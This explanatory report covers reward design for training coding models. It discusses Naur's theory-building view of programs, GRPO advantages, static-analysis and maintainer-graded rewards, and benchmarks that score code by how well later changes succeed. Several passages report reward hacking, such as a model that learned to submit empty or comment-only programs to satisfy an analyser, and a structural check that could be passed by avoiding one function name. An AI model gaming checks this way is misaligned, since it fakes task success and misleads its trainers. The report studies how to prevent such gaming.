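# Rewarding understanding rather than correctness when training coding models

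## What understanding a program means, and how coding models are trained

Coding models are language models that write, repair and extend software. Many now work as agents that read a project's files, edit them, run commands, look at the results and try again. Developers first train these models on existing text and code, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic procedure scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the reward, usually comes from running tests, which a computer can do quickly and without human judgment.

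Passing tests shows that a program does what the tests check, but not that its author understood the problem or that the next person to work on the code will be able to change it without making a mess. A reward for understanding would have to cover both, which requires a definition of understanding concrete enough to measure, and the most useful one is about forty years old.

### The theory of a program

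In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, with the program text and its documentation as by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, using the word as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did. In this sense, someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. Having the theory of Newton's mechanics, for example, requires recognising that it applies to both pendulums and planets, as well as being able to recite that force equals mass times acceleration.

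A programmer who has the theory of a program can, on this account, do three things that go beyond what the documents record:

1. Explain how the program relates to the world: which real activity each part of the text handles, and where in the text to find a given activity.
2. Justify each part, in other words say why it is the way it is.
3. Modify the program well when someone asks for something new, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

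Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and got the annotated source code, a lot of written design discussion, and the right to ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed extensions that did not use facilities discussed at length in the documentation, and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer useful.

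Nothing in the story suggests that group B's patches would have made the compiler give wrong results. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that are "all correct" in behaviour, but some extend the existing design and others are merely added on top of it. Naur held that only someone who has the theory can tell the difference.

Modification is the easiest of the three abilities to score. Explanations and justifications are prose, which somebody has to judge. Justifications also have no answer key, since Naur thought they ultimately rest on the programmer's intuitive knowledge. A modification produces a program that runs, so a computer can check whether the program has the new behaviour and still has the old. The check is the same whoever made the change, so a researcher can give one request to several successors (the models or people who carry out later changes) and count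 how many succeed.

One correct change is weak evidence of understanding, because someone can write a correct patch without understanding the program. In the compiler story, the harm from the patches showed up in later changes. A score based on modifying programs therefore has to include at least the next change, and preferably several.

### What a reward can reach

Naur claimed that nobody can write down a program's theory in full. To modify a program well, a programmer has to notice when a new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur held that no list of criteria can capture this resemblance, just as none can capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. He called reviving it from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and thought a new team would usually do better to discard the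 program text and solve the problem afresh.

This limits what a training system can reward. The system works from the model's output, such as code, comments, and design notes. If the claim is right, those texts never contain the whole theory, however good they are. The system can, however, base the reward on whether a successor, starting from the texts, can rebuild a theory good enough for the next change.

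Goedecke points out in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that coding agents cannot retain a theory of a codebase, so they have to build one from scratch each time they start. A program maintained by an agent alone is therefore dead, in the 1985 sense, at the end of every session, whereas a human team may keep one alive for decades.

The evidence for the strong claim is thin. Besides the compiler, Naur gives one other case, an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Its long-serving fault-finders easily cleared up problems that had defeated other programmers who had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff. Naur knew both cases from experience or from people involved. He complained in the same essay that advocates of programming methods had never run proper controlled experiments, but his own claim lacks them too. The two cases show that the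 documentation those groups wrote was not enough for those readers. The conclusion "strictly impossible" rests on the philosophical argument about likeness, which readers may or may not accept.

Some recent writers reject outright the view that the theory of a program is held in minds. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside minds, mainly in code, where others can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) relies instead on well-composed natural language, an approach that later experiments on written explanations tested.

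*Holding A Theory*, an essay on the 1985 paper, takes a position in between, that code carries part of the theory as traces a reader can follow. Group B had the same pages as group A but failed because it did not know which of them mattered. This reading is the most helpful for designing a reward, because it means code can convey more or less of a theory. Two programs with identical behaviour can differ in how quickly a newcomer finds the parts that matter, and that difference is enough for a reward, even if the code does not convey the whole theory.

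### Whether a language model can hold a theory

Goedecke argues, with reservations, that coding agents can build theories of the programs they work on. Agents make working changes to large codebases, which is hard to explain if such changes require a theory and agents have none. In their logs, agents also form hypotheses about how the system works, try to confirm them, and revise them as they go. Goedecke concedes that agents may be matching patterns from their training data, or building small local theories that fail when too many are stacked together. They do well on ordinary web applications but may do less well on very unusual programs. In daily work, however, about 80% of what the agents produce does not fit Goedecke's own understanding of the system and is immediately sent back or discarded. Only about 10% ends up in a proposed change.

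The blogger Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that language models cannot build a theory of a program. People develop theories by doing the work, whereas language models take in the written output of other people's work, which by Ryle's definition can never be the theory. On this view, a model that seems to explain a program only appears to have a theory of it. *Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)* (2025) agrees, answering "Not really" to the question of whether agents can build this kind of theory, and attributes talk of models that think and know to human projection.

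The first half of Dave's argument fits a model that has only read text. It fits less well after reinforcement learning on code, in which the model edits real projects, runs them and has to deal with the results. The second half is harder to answer, but it matters less for training, because a reward can only depend on what a model does. If no explanation and no successful modification would count as evidence of a theory, the dispute is about what minds are, and no experiment on code will settle it.

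Two experiments bear on the part that can be tested. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the internal activations of two medium-sized open models during 22,714 runs on real repositories, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about the program from those activations. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.83 in predicting whether the current code passed its full test suite. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random passing case above a random failing one; guessing gives 0.5.) Probes also predicted the outcome of edits the agent had not yet made, better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead in runs with a median length of 52 steps.

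So something in the model tracks the program and where it is heading, but it is unclear whether that amounts to much of a theory. A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it, and some of the signal could come from how hard the task looks. The four properties that Silva and colleagues probed all concern parsing and test results, not why the code is built as it is.

The other experiment, in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026), tested the limits of six agents on 6,840 artificial editing tasks, such as passing a new parameter down a chain of up to 200 functions. The agents were close to perfect on most of these, largely because they wrote small scripts to search and edit the code. So the researchers built a task that is hard to script. The agent gets two classes (bundles of related code) whose lines mostly compute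 the same things but look different, and has to move everything they share into a common parent while leaving the real differences in place. Accuracy fell steeply as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200.

The merged code still behaved correctly in over 90% of cases. The agents mostly failed because they didn't recognise equivalent lines, so they left too much code in the separate classes. Accuracy rose most when the researchers stopped renaming the variables, which suggests that agents rely on names to work out what code does. Group B made the same sort of mistake, getting the behaviour right but failing to notice structure. However, the experiment uses random arithmetic with no real-world purpose, so it tests only the ability to recognise similarities between pieces of code, whereas Naur cared more about similarities between situations.

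This evidence suggests that models hold something that serves some of the purposes of a theory of the program, though unevenly, and that they lose it when the session ends. Training therefore has something to improve.

### How training on tests works

The standard method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives two typical checks: running unit tests on code, and comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. For a software task, one round goes like this:

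1. The trainer picks a task. In the formulation of *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) a task has three parts: a repository in some starting state, a description of the issue, and a verifier that can run.
2. The model attempts the task several times, always from the same starting state. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The verifier scores each attempt. *CUA-SWE* (2026) describes a careful procedure: start from a clean copy of the project, transfer only the edits that the task permits, rebuild the application, run the tests. The usual score is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also returns 0 if the tests take longer than three seconds.
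4. The trainer compares each score with the average of the group.
5. An update to the model's parameters makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

The comparison in step 4 is the core of GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. With n attempts at a task and rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the simplest form of the calculation is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

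where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i: its reward minus the group mean. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Every piece of text that the model produced in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A well-chosen data structure and a pointless detour earn equal credit if they occur in the same successful run.

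*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics, with 64 attempts per question and rewards from a learned scoring model instead of a fixed check. GRPO was attractive because it needed fewer computing resources. The earlier standard algorithm used a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. The original formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) dropped this division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. At least two documented cases of training for code have dropped it too, in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool.

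Cursor's reason matters for any reward that goes beyond correctness. When every attempt in a group is equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour. Suppose all attempts in a group pass and half of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for tidiness. The division gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had passed and half had failed. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005.

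When the reward is only pass or fail, a group of attempts that all pass or all fail has advantages of zero throughout, and the model learns nothing from it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt and n is the number of attempts. At p = 0.9 and eight attempts, that is 43%. For a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, the paper puts the share of such groups at 44%, again with eight attempts each. In coding, eight passing attempts might range from an elegant extension of the design to group B's kind of patch, and a pass-or-fail reward scores them all the same. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* gives this as its reason for refining rewards among attempts with the same test result.

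Cursor rewards succinct code and conformity with software engineering principles as well as correctness. It added further rewards when problems appeared during training, such as when the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. But *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025, found that rewards from compiling and running code remain dominant.

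### Immediate checks and delayed signals

A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a known input and checks the result. Hidden tests are tests that the trainer uses for scoring but never shows to the model, so that the model cannot write code to fit them. Static analysis examines code without running it, and can flag problems such as type errors, unused variables and duplicated code. It can also measure cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches or loops scores 1, and each simple branch or loop adds 1.

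All of these are available as soon as the model finishes. A delayed signal is evidence about a piece of code that appears only after later work on it. The clearest example is whether a successor can complete a follow-up task, which is a later request to change the same code. In the compiler story, the delayed signal took ten years to appear. Training cannot wait that long, so researchers who want such a signal have to set the follow-up tasks themselves and have a successor attempt them immediately.

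## What tests and static analysis reward, and what they miss

An online shop charges €5 to deliver a parcel of up to 2 kg and €9 for anything heavier. Delivery to an island costs €4 extra. Orders of €100 or more ship free, except for the island surcharge. Suppose a trainer collects three attempts from a model at writing a function that calculates the charge.

One attempt, the rule-based version, follows the shop's pricing rules:

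```python
SUPPLEMENT = {"mainland": 0, "island": 4}

def shipping_cost(weight, region, order_value):
    base = 9 if weight > 2 else 5
    if order_value >= 100:
        base = 0
    return base + SUPPLEMENT[region]
```

Another, the tangled version, treats every combination as a special case:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, region, order_value):
    if region == "island":
        if order_value >= 100:
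            return 4
        if weight > 2:
            return 13
        return 9
    if order_value >= 100:
        return 0
    if weight > 2:
        return 9
    return 5
```

The last attempt looks like the rule-based version, but it wrongly makes the whole charge zero for large orders, so an islander who spends €100 pays nothing.

Six hidden tests cover the six combinations. The rule-based and tangled versions pass all of them and the wrong version fails one, so a pass-or-fail reward gives them 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.67 and the GRPO advantages are +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67, so the update reinforces the rule-based and tangled versions equally.

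The two versions are far from equal for the next programmer who has to change the code. Suppose the shop raises the island supplement to €5. In the rule-based version, the programmer changes one number, next to the word "island". In the tangled version, the supplement is part of three numbers: the 4, the 13 and the upper 9. The lower 9 is the price of a heavy parcel on the mainland, so it must stay the same. None of this is written in the code, so the programmer has to work out the pricing rules again from the totals. The tangled version also grows faster. With five regions and four weight bands, it needs 25 separate cases, whereas the rule-based version needs five supplements, four base prices and the rule about large orders.

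The wrong version's negative advantage applies to the whole attempt, so the update also penalises the good structure that this version shares with the rule-based one. If tidy and tangled attempts fail equally often, these effects cancel out over many tasks, and the model's habits stay roughly the same. But training favours tangled code if it passes more often, perhaps because spelling out each case is a safe way to get each one right.

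One refinement is to reward the share of tests that pass. In the example, this changes only the wrong version's score, from 0 to 0.83. The share can also mislead about correctness, as *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Dozens of tests may check the same feature, which then counts dozens of times. Most tests in a real project check behaviour that already worked before the model changed the code, and most are easy. When the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the raw share, its performance soon collapsed.

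Their own method gives more weight to tests that fewer kinds of patch pass, and none to tests that every patch passes. A model trained this way solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, on the first attempt, compared with 34.6% for one trained with a pass-or-fail reward. But the method first groups patches with identical test results, so it would treat the rule-based and tangled calculators as the same patch.

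### How often correct code has poor structure

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NITR, a benchmark designed to catch programs like the tangled calculator. The researchers wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that a model can meet either by following the project's design or by taking a shortcut. Hidden functional tests check the code's behaviour, and a hidden structural check, tailored to each project, looks for signs of the shortcut. The researchers ran 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models on every project. In 64 of the 483 outcomes, the code passed every functional test but failed the structural check.

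That is 13.3% of all 483 outcomes, but only 239 outcomes passed all the functional tests. The rest failed the tests or did not compile, so a test-based reward would give them nothing. Of the 239 that would have earned a full reward, 27% had a structural fault that the researchers had set out to catch.

In the simplest case, the model had to extend a function called `add` to more number types over three steps. Of the 23 configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. C++ allows one general definition to serve all types, and the structural check required something like that. In another case, the model had to pass data from one module to its neighbour. Fifteen configurations produced working code in which the function that passed the data also did part of the receiving module's job.

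In the same counts, test results seem to be a poor guide to structure. Of the outcomes that passed the tests, 73% also passed the structural check, compared with 75% of those that compiled but failed the tests. This comparison is rough because it pools projects of very different difficulty, and because code that leaves out half of the requested feature may contain no shortcut to detect.

Models did worst where a change had to respect the boundaries between parts of a program. Only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded in the two projects about avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules. No configuration solved the project that asks for repeated extensions to a pricing scheme, which is the one closest to the shipping calculator. Zhu and colleagues list it among the projects in which code worked at first and then broke under later requests. Across the benchmark, configurations solved 53.5% of the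 projects with a single request but only 20.6% of those with several, where each request applies to the code written for the previous one. Early shortcuts that cause later trouble could explain this gap, although a longer series of requests also gives more chances for an ordinary bug.

The researchers designed the projects to make shortcuts tempting, so 27% is not an estimate for everyday work. The models date from early 2026 or before, and the agents among them could read files but not run anything. The structural checks also depend on the researchers' view of good design, and some are little more than text searches. One searches for `std::stoi`, a standard function that turns text into a number, because its use in that project suggests the model wrote a second parser when one already existed. A model trained against this check could simply learn to avoid the name. Some C++ programmers would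 also consider four one-line copies of `add` harmless. The structural check can't show whether they are right, because the researchers didn't follow up by asking for a fifth type.

### Static analysis as a reward

A trainer who wants to separate the two correct calculators could run a static analyser on them and add the result to the reward. On programs this small, the analyser would barely distinguish them. The tangled version has a cyclomatic complexity of 6 and the rule-based version 3, and analysers are commonly set to flag only values above 10. The analyser would more likely flag both functions for lacking type annotations and a docstring (a short description at the top of a function), which a model can add to either version without changing its structure. Static analysis does detect this kind of tangle once it is large enough. With 25 cases, the tangled version's complexity would reach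 25 and the analyser would flag it.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a reward from an analyser that gives 1 to a program in which it finds no faults and 0 to any other. In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to submit empty programs or only comments, which scored 1 because they contained no code that could be faulty.

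The final reward, REAL, is a weighted average of the detector's result and the share of unit tests passed. Code that does not run scores −1. In most comparisons, models trained on REAL were better than earlier methods at producing code that was both correct and free of detected faults.

For maintainability, however, "free of faults" meant that MyPy, a tool that checks whether Python code uses types consistently, reported no errors. MyPy catches mistakes such as a temperature converter that labels its input as text and then does arithmetic on it, but consistent types are a small part of what makes a program easy to change. The solutions in this part of the study also averaged only 152 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for good or bad structure.

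Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a much broader score. Their library combines existing tools with new checks, and looks for problems such as excessive complexity, unused code, missing docstrings, hard-coded passwords and loops that never end. Each finding has a weight between 0.5 and 10, depending on its severity, and the quality score is

r = 1 / (1 + W)

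where W is the total weight of the findings. A program with no findings scores 1. A single low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, halves the score, and a single critical one cuts it to 0.09. In the full reward, correct formatting counts for 20%, the share of tests passed for 30% and quality for 50%.

The researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 200 Python problems, once with the quality score in the reward and once without. For Qwen 2.5 3B, including the quality score in the reward raised that score on unseen problems from 0.77 to 0.88, and the share of tests passed rose too, from 0.57 to 0.69. To check whether the model had only learned to satisfy the analyser, they showed experts pairs of solutions from the two trained versions of Qwen, without saying which was which. The experts preferred the solution from the version trained with the quality score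 in 78.6% of 159 comparisons.

This is good evidence that a static score can improve code in ways that people notice. But people were asked only to click on the snippet that looked better, and nobody had to change either one, so the result doesn't show whether the code was easier to change. In the paper's main example, the quality-trained model leaves out an unused import, adds type annotations and handles empty input at the start. These are real improvements, but a model could make all of them to the tangled calculator and whoever worked on it next would still be just as puzzled by the two 9s.

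The weights can also reward failing code more than working code. Clean code that fails every test can earn 0.7 under this formula, while code that passes every test but has a quality score of 0.2 earns only 0.6. This may be why the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, saw its share of tests passed fall from 0.31 to 0.22 while its quality score rose from 0.79 to 0.86. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer holds only for the other two models. Masud and colleagues recommend rewarding secondary goals only in code that already works, where possible, which would remove the incentive to write clean code that fails.

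### Quality techniques against simple sampling

Robeyns and Aitchison compared their model with one trained without the quality score. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, used a harder baseline, best-of-n sampling, in which the user asks an ordinary model for n programs, ranks them with an automatic score and keeps the best one. This takes more computing but no special training or prompting. If a technique that also calls the model several times doesn't beat this baseline, its gains may come only from the extra calls.

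Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of techniques meant to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. The techniques include prompting for clean code, feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model, having a second model review the code, and training. Only 70 studies measured any kind of quality besides the one the technique was meant to improve. Of the reported quality gains, nearly three in ten came with no information about correctness, and in about another quarter correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

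Kadam then tested 66 of the techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. On their main target, 51 did better than a single ordinary attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% margin of error, and 22 fell behind it by that much. If none of the techniques really differed from best-of-n, chance alone would put one or two of the 66 ahead (2.5% of 66 is 1.65) and as many behind, so chance could explain the single winner but not the 22 that did worse.

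For reward design, the most useful results come from a smaller comparison of ten techniques on four models, with equal numbers of calls. Feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model and training on quality both beat best-of-n, but only on the number of issues the analysers counted. Another language model, acting as an independent judge, rated the code from the feedback loop lower on all four models. Best-of-n, which ranked programs partly by an analyser's findings, had a similar weakness. On both Gemma models, it passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew, presumably because more samples make it more likely that a wrong program will rank highly.

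These results do not contradict the experts' judgement of Qwen. Robeyns and Aitchison compared single attempts from two trained models, and Kadam also found that most techniques beat a single attempt. Nobody has shown that the quality-trained Qwen would beat the other version if that version could make eight attempts and submit the cleanest. Even if the two tied, the quality training would be useful, because the model it produces writes the better code on its first attempt and needs no extra calls. But the comparison gives little reason to think that optimising harder for the same analyser score would improve the code's structure.

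Kadam's independent measures of maintainability were complexity and the ratings of two judge models. Neither involves anyone changing the code, so the comparison could fail to show that a technique made programs easier to modify.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

A maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a project, can see things that an analyser can't. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three well-known Python projects reviewed the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

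Some of these rejections concerned style or the project's standards. In others, the patch broke something else or did not fix the issue, so part of the gap comes from errors the tests missed. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents could not respond to comments, which human contributors usually can.

The adjustment for noise was large. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. A trainer who used one maintainer's verdict as the reward would give 0 to nearly a third of the patches the project had already accepted. The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

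One way to reduce this noise is to settle the standards before anyone sees an attempt. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that does so. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks and the criteria for grading them. The grading combines several methods:

- Hidden tests check the behaviour. If a valid solution uses different names from the ones the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests to it.
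- The project's own build and style checks have to pass.
- The grader runs the tests that the model wrote on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch edits that go beyond the task.
- A language model compares the change with the maintainer's written standards for design and readability.

Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a change that failed it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted sum of the criteria it meets. Each task's author checks the grading by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and by writing a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

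The rule about the model's own tests comes closest here to checking understanding directly. Lu and colleagues present it as evidence that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test. The rule excludes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it is weak evidence on its own. A test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code simply because the function isn't there yet.

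In the shipping example, this kind of grading would separate the two correct calculators. Suppose the maintainer considers good structure desirable but not essential, and gives it 40% of the score. The rule-based version then scores 1, the tangled version 0.6 and the wrong version 0, with advantages of +0.47, +0.07 and −0.53. If the maintainer instead requires good structure for any credit, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Training would then discourage the tangled version as much as the wrong one, which may be too harsh for code that works.

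These standards are still hard for current models to meet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than its predecessor. It also puts more weight on things a contributor should work out without being told, such as reusing the project's existing abstractions or fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%.

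One failed correctness check also brings the score to zero, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to structure. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model made by training Kimi K3 further on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for cost. The reward has no separate term for structure, yet SWE-2 scored 23.9% on FrontierCode 2.0, about six points more than Kimi K3. Because the score depends on both structure and correctness, training for success may have improved the design of the code, or the model may just have passed more of the correctness checks.

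A merge verdict is a closer measure of understanding than a test result or an analyser's score. Like group A in the compiler story, FrontierCode's maintainers have the theory of the program, and their criteria put some of it into a form that a computer can apply. To find the same bug in a second place, a model also needs the sense of resemblance that Naur thought no list of criteria could capture. To test for this, the maintainer only has to list the places where the bug occurs in one particular task and check whether the model finds them.

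The method is labor-intensive, and the developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Yao and colleagues used 2,038 training problems for maintainability alone. At that rate, the same number of tasks would take over 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. The criteria also cover only what the maintainer thought of in advance.

Maintainers' judgments about code are often predictions about what will happen when someone changes it. One FrontierCode task asks the model to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output, where `LOG_WARNING` also writes. Users would see the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker. If somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING`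 to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen. The maintainer is probably right that this would cause trouble, and a trainer can find out by asking a successor to make that change.

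## How to score code by the success of later changes

Several groups now judge code by having a model change it, mostly to compare coding models and seldom to train them. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Have an author, usually a model, write a first version of a program.
2. Freeze that version, so that the author can't improve it after learning what comes next.
3. Issue follow-up tasks that the author has not seen. They can come from a real project's history, or the researcher can invent them.
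4. Give each task, with a fresh copy of the frozen code, to a fixed successor. This can be the same model as the author, a weaker model or a person.
5. Run hidden tests on the result, covering both the new behaviour and the old. The score can be completion alone, or it can also count the successor's effort.
6. Give the same successor the same tasks on another version of the program, and compare the scores.

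Without the comparison in step 6, the score mixes the quality of the code with the difficulty of the tasks. Zeng, Liu and Lin (*Multi-step SWE*, 2026) gave nine recent models 69 long projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, such as taking a Lua interpreter through successive versions of the language. Agents started each request from the code they had written for the previous ones. They completed 70.2% of the requests that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Bad code from one request may well have caused the next to fail. But some projects are harder than others, and an agent that fails one request in a hard project would probably fail the next from any starting point. Starting each request from a reference solution would separate these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

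### Invented changes to small programs

MaintainBench follows the procedure closely, on small programs. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, built it from existing programming exercises, which they extended into more than 500 Python tasks. GPT-4o drafted a changed version of each exercise, with a solution and tests, and experts corrected the ones that failed. The changes are of four kinds, which for the shipping calculator might look like this:

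- Extending the function: calculate the charge for an order split into several parcels.
- Changing the interface: accept one order object instead of three separate values.
- Changing the data structure: keep the prices in a table.
- Handling errors: reject a negative weight.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote first versions of the code, as did several systems built on such models. A fixed successor model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then made the changes. The main score is the share of tasks in which at least one of the successor's five tries passed the tests.

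The researchers built one of the systems, MaintainCoder, themselves. It splits the work among several agents, which analyse the requirements, choose design patterns (standard ways of organising code), review the design, write the program and debug it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the original code for the tasks of mixed difficulty, successors changed it successfully 35.5% of the time without MaintainCoder and 50.5% with it. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code, MaintainCoder raised the success rate only from 59.5% to 62.5% on these tasks, but from 21.9% to 36.7% on one set of competition problems.

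The static measures predicted these results poorly. One of them, the maintainability index, combines complexity with other counts, and a higher value is meant to be better. On another set of competition problems, a system called AgentCoder raised the index of GPT-4o-mini's code from 57.8 to 62.5, but cyclomatic complexity worsened from 6.06 to 7.28, and successors' success rate on that code fell from 24.2% to 18.2%.

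It is less clear that MaintainCoder's gains come from better design. Wang and colleagues also ran it without the agent that executes and repairs the first version. In three of the six comparisons, successors did worse on its code than on code the same model wrote directly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with a program that works. The exercises are small, so a correct first version also contains most of the answer to the follow-up task, even if it is badly organised. A trainer who wants to reward structure should compare only versions that pass the original tests.

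MaintainBench also measures only one change ahead. Wang and colleagues define a program's maintenance cost as the expected effort of all its future changes, with later ones counting for less. They keep only the first term, the effort of the next change, and estimate it by averaging over several possible changes. This makes the measurement much less work, but it would miss damage that builds up over several changes, as it did in Naur's compiler story.

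### Changes from real projects

Project histories contain long series of real requests, together with tests. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) used six popular Python projects to build SWE-STEP, which covers 963 pull requests (proposed changes to a project). It has 168 tasks, each a series of 3 to 11 pull requests in their original order. They kept a pull request only if its new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it.

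The experiment used five models on a subset of 15 tasks with 80 pull requests. In the isolated setting, each pull request started from the developers' own code. In the sequential setting, it started from the code the agent had left after the earlier pull requests, and the agent kept its memory of them.

| Model | Completed, isolated | Completed, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.25% | 43.75% |
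| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.25% | 48.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.75% | 43.75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.25% | 31.25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.75% | 32.5% |

Every model did worse on its own code, but the subset is small and the losses were uneven. The five models together completed 57 fewer requests in the sequential setting, and 34 of those were in one project, Sqlglot, which made up a quarter of the requests.

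The main cause of failure that the researchers identified was the agent working on an earlier request again, not poor code. They had Gemini 3 Pro classify 45 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it attributed 20 of them to this cause. In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in how the pandas library reads nested data. It thought test results left over from a previous request belonged to the current one, and rewrote the wrong feature. Such a failure doesn't show how easy the code was to change. When the aim is to score code, a frozen version should include only the code, and the successor should start with no logs or conversation from earlier work.

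*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It contains 304 real bug fixes from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains. The fixes in a chain must overlap in the files, functions or classes they touch, because a later task that never touches the earlier code can't test it. Each of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted each bug on the developers' code and on the code it had produced for the earlier bugs. On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs on the developers' code, but only 36.5% on their own code with no memory of the earlier work. With that memory, they fixed 36.9%, which is almost the same.

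The researchers had selected chains in which another model could fix most of the bugs on the developers' code, which probably makes the gap look somewhat larger. Still, accuracy fell for all seven models under each of three ways of managing the agent's context. Two of their examples show how an early patch can spoil a later one:

- In the hardware design library Amaranth, the developers' fix changed four files. The agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed.
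- In the medical imaging library MONAI, the developers' fix covered five files, and the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test then failed, although the agent had made the correct change to the file in question.

A delayed signal should catch the kind of harm seen in the Amaranth case. The MONAI case is harder to judge because the bug report did not mention the other three files, and the later test relied on changes the developers had made to them. A different design might have served users just as well and still failed that test, because people write real follow-up tests for one particular version of the program.

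Shastry and colleagues reduce this unfairness by telling the agent which function names and parameters the tests expect. Zeng and colleagues instead test almost entirely from outside, through commands, network messages or file formats, so the program's internal structure can vary freely. Testing from outside is better for a reward meant to compare structures, because prescribing the functions also prescribes part of the design.

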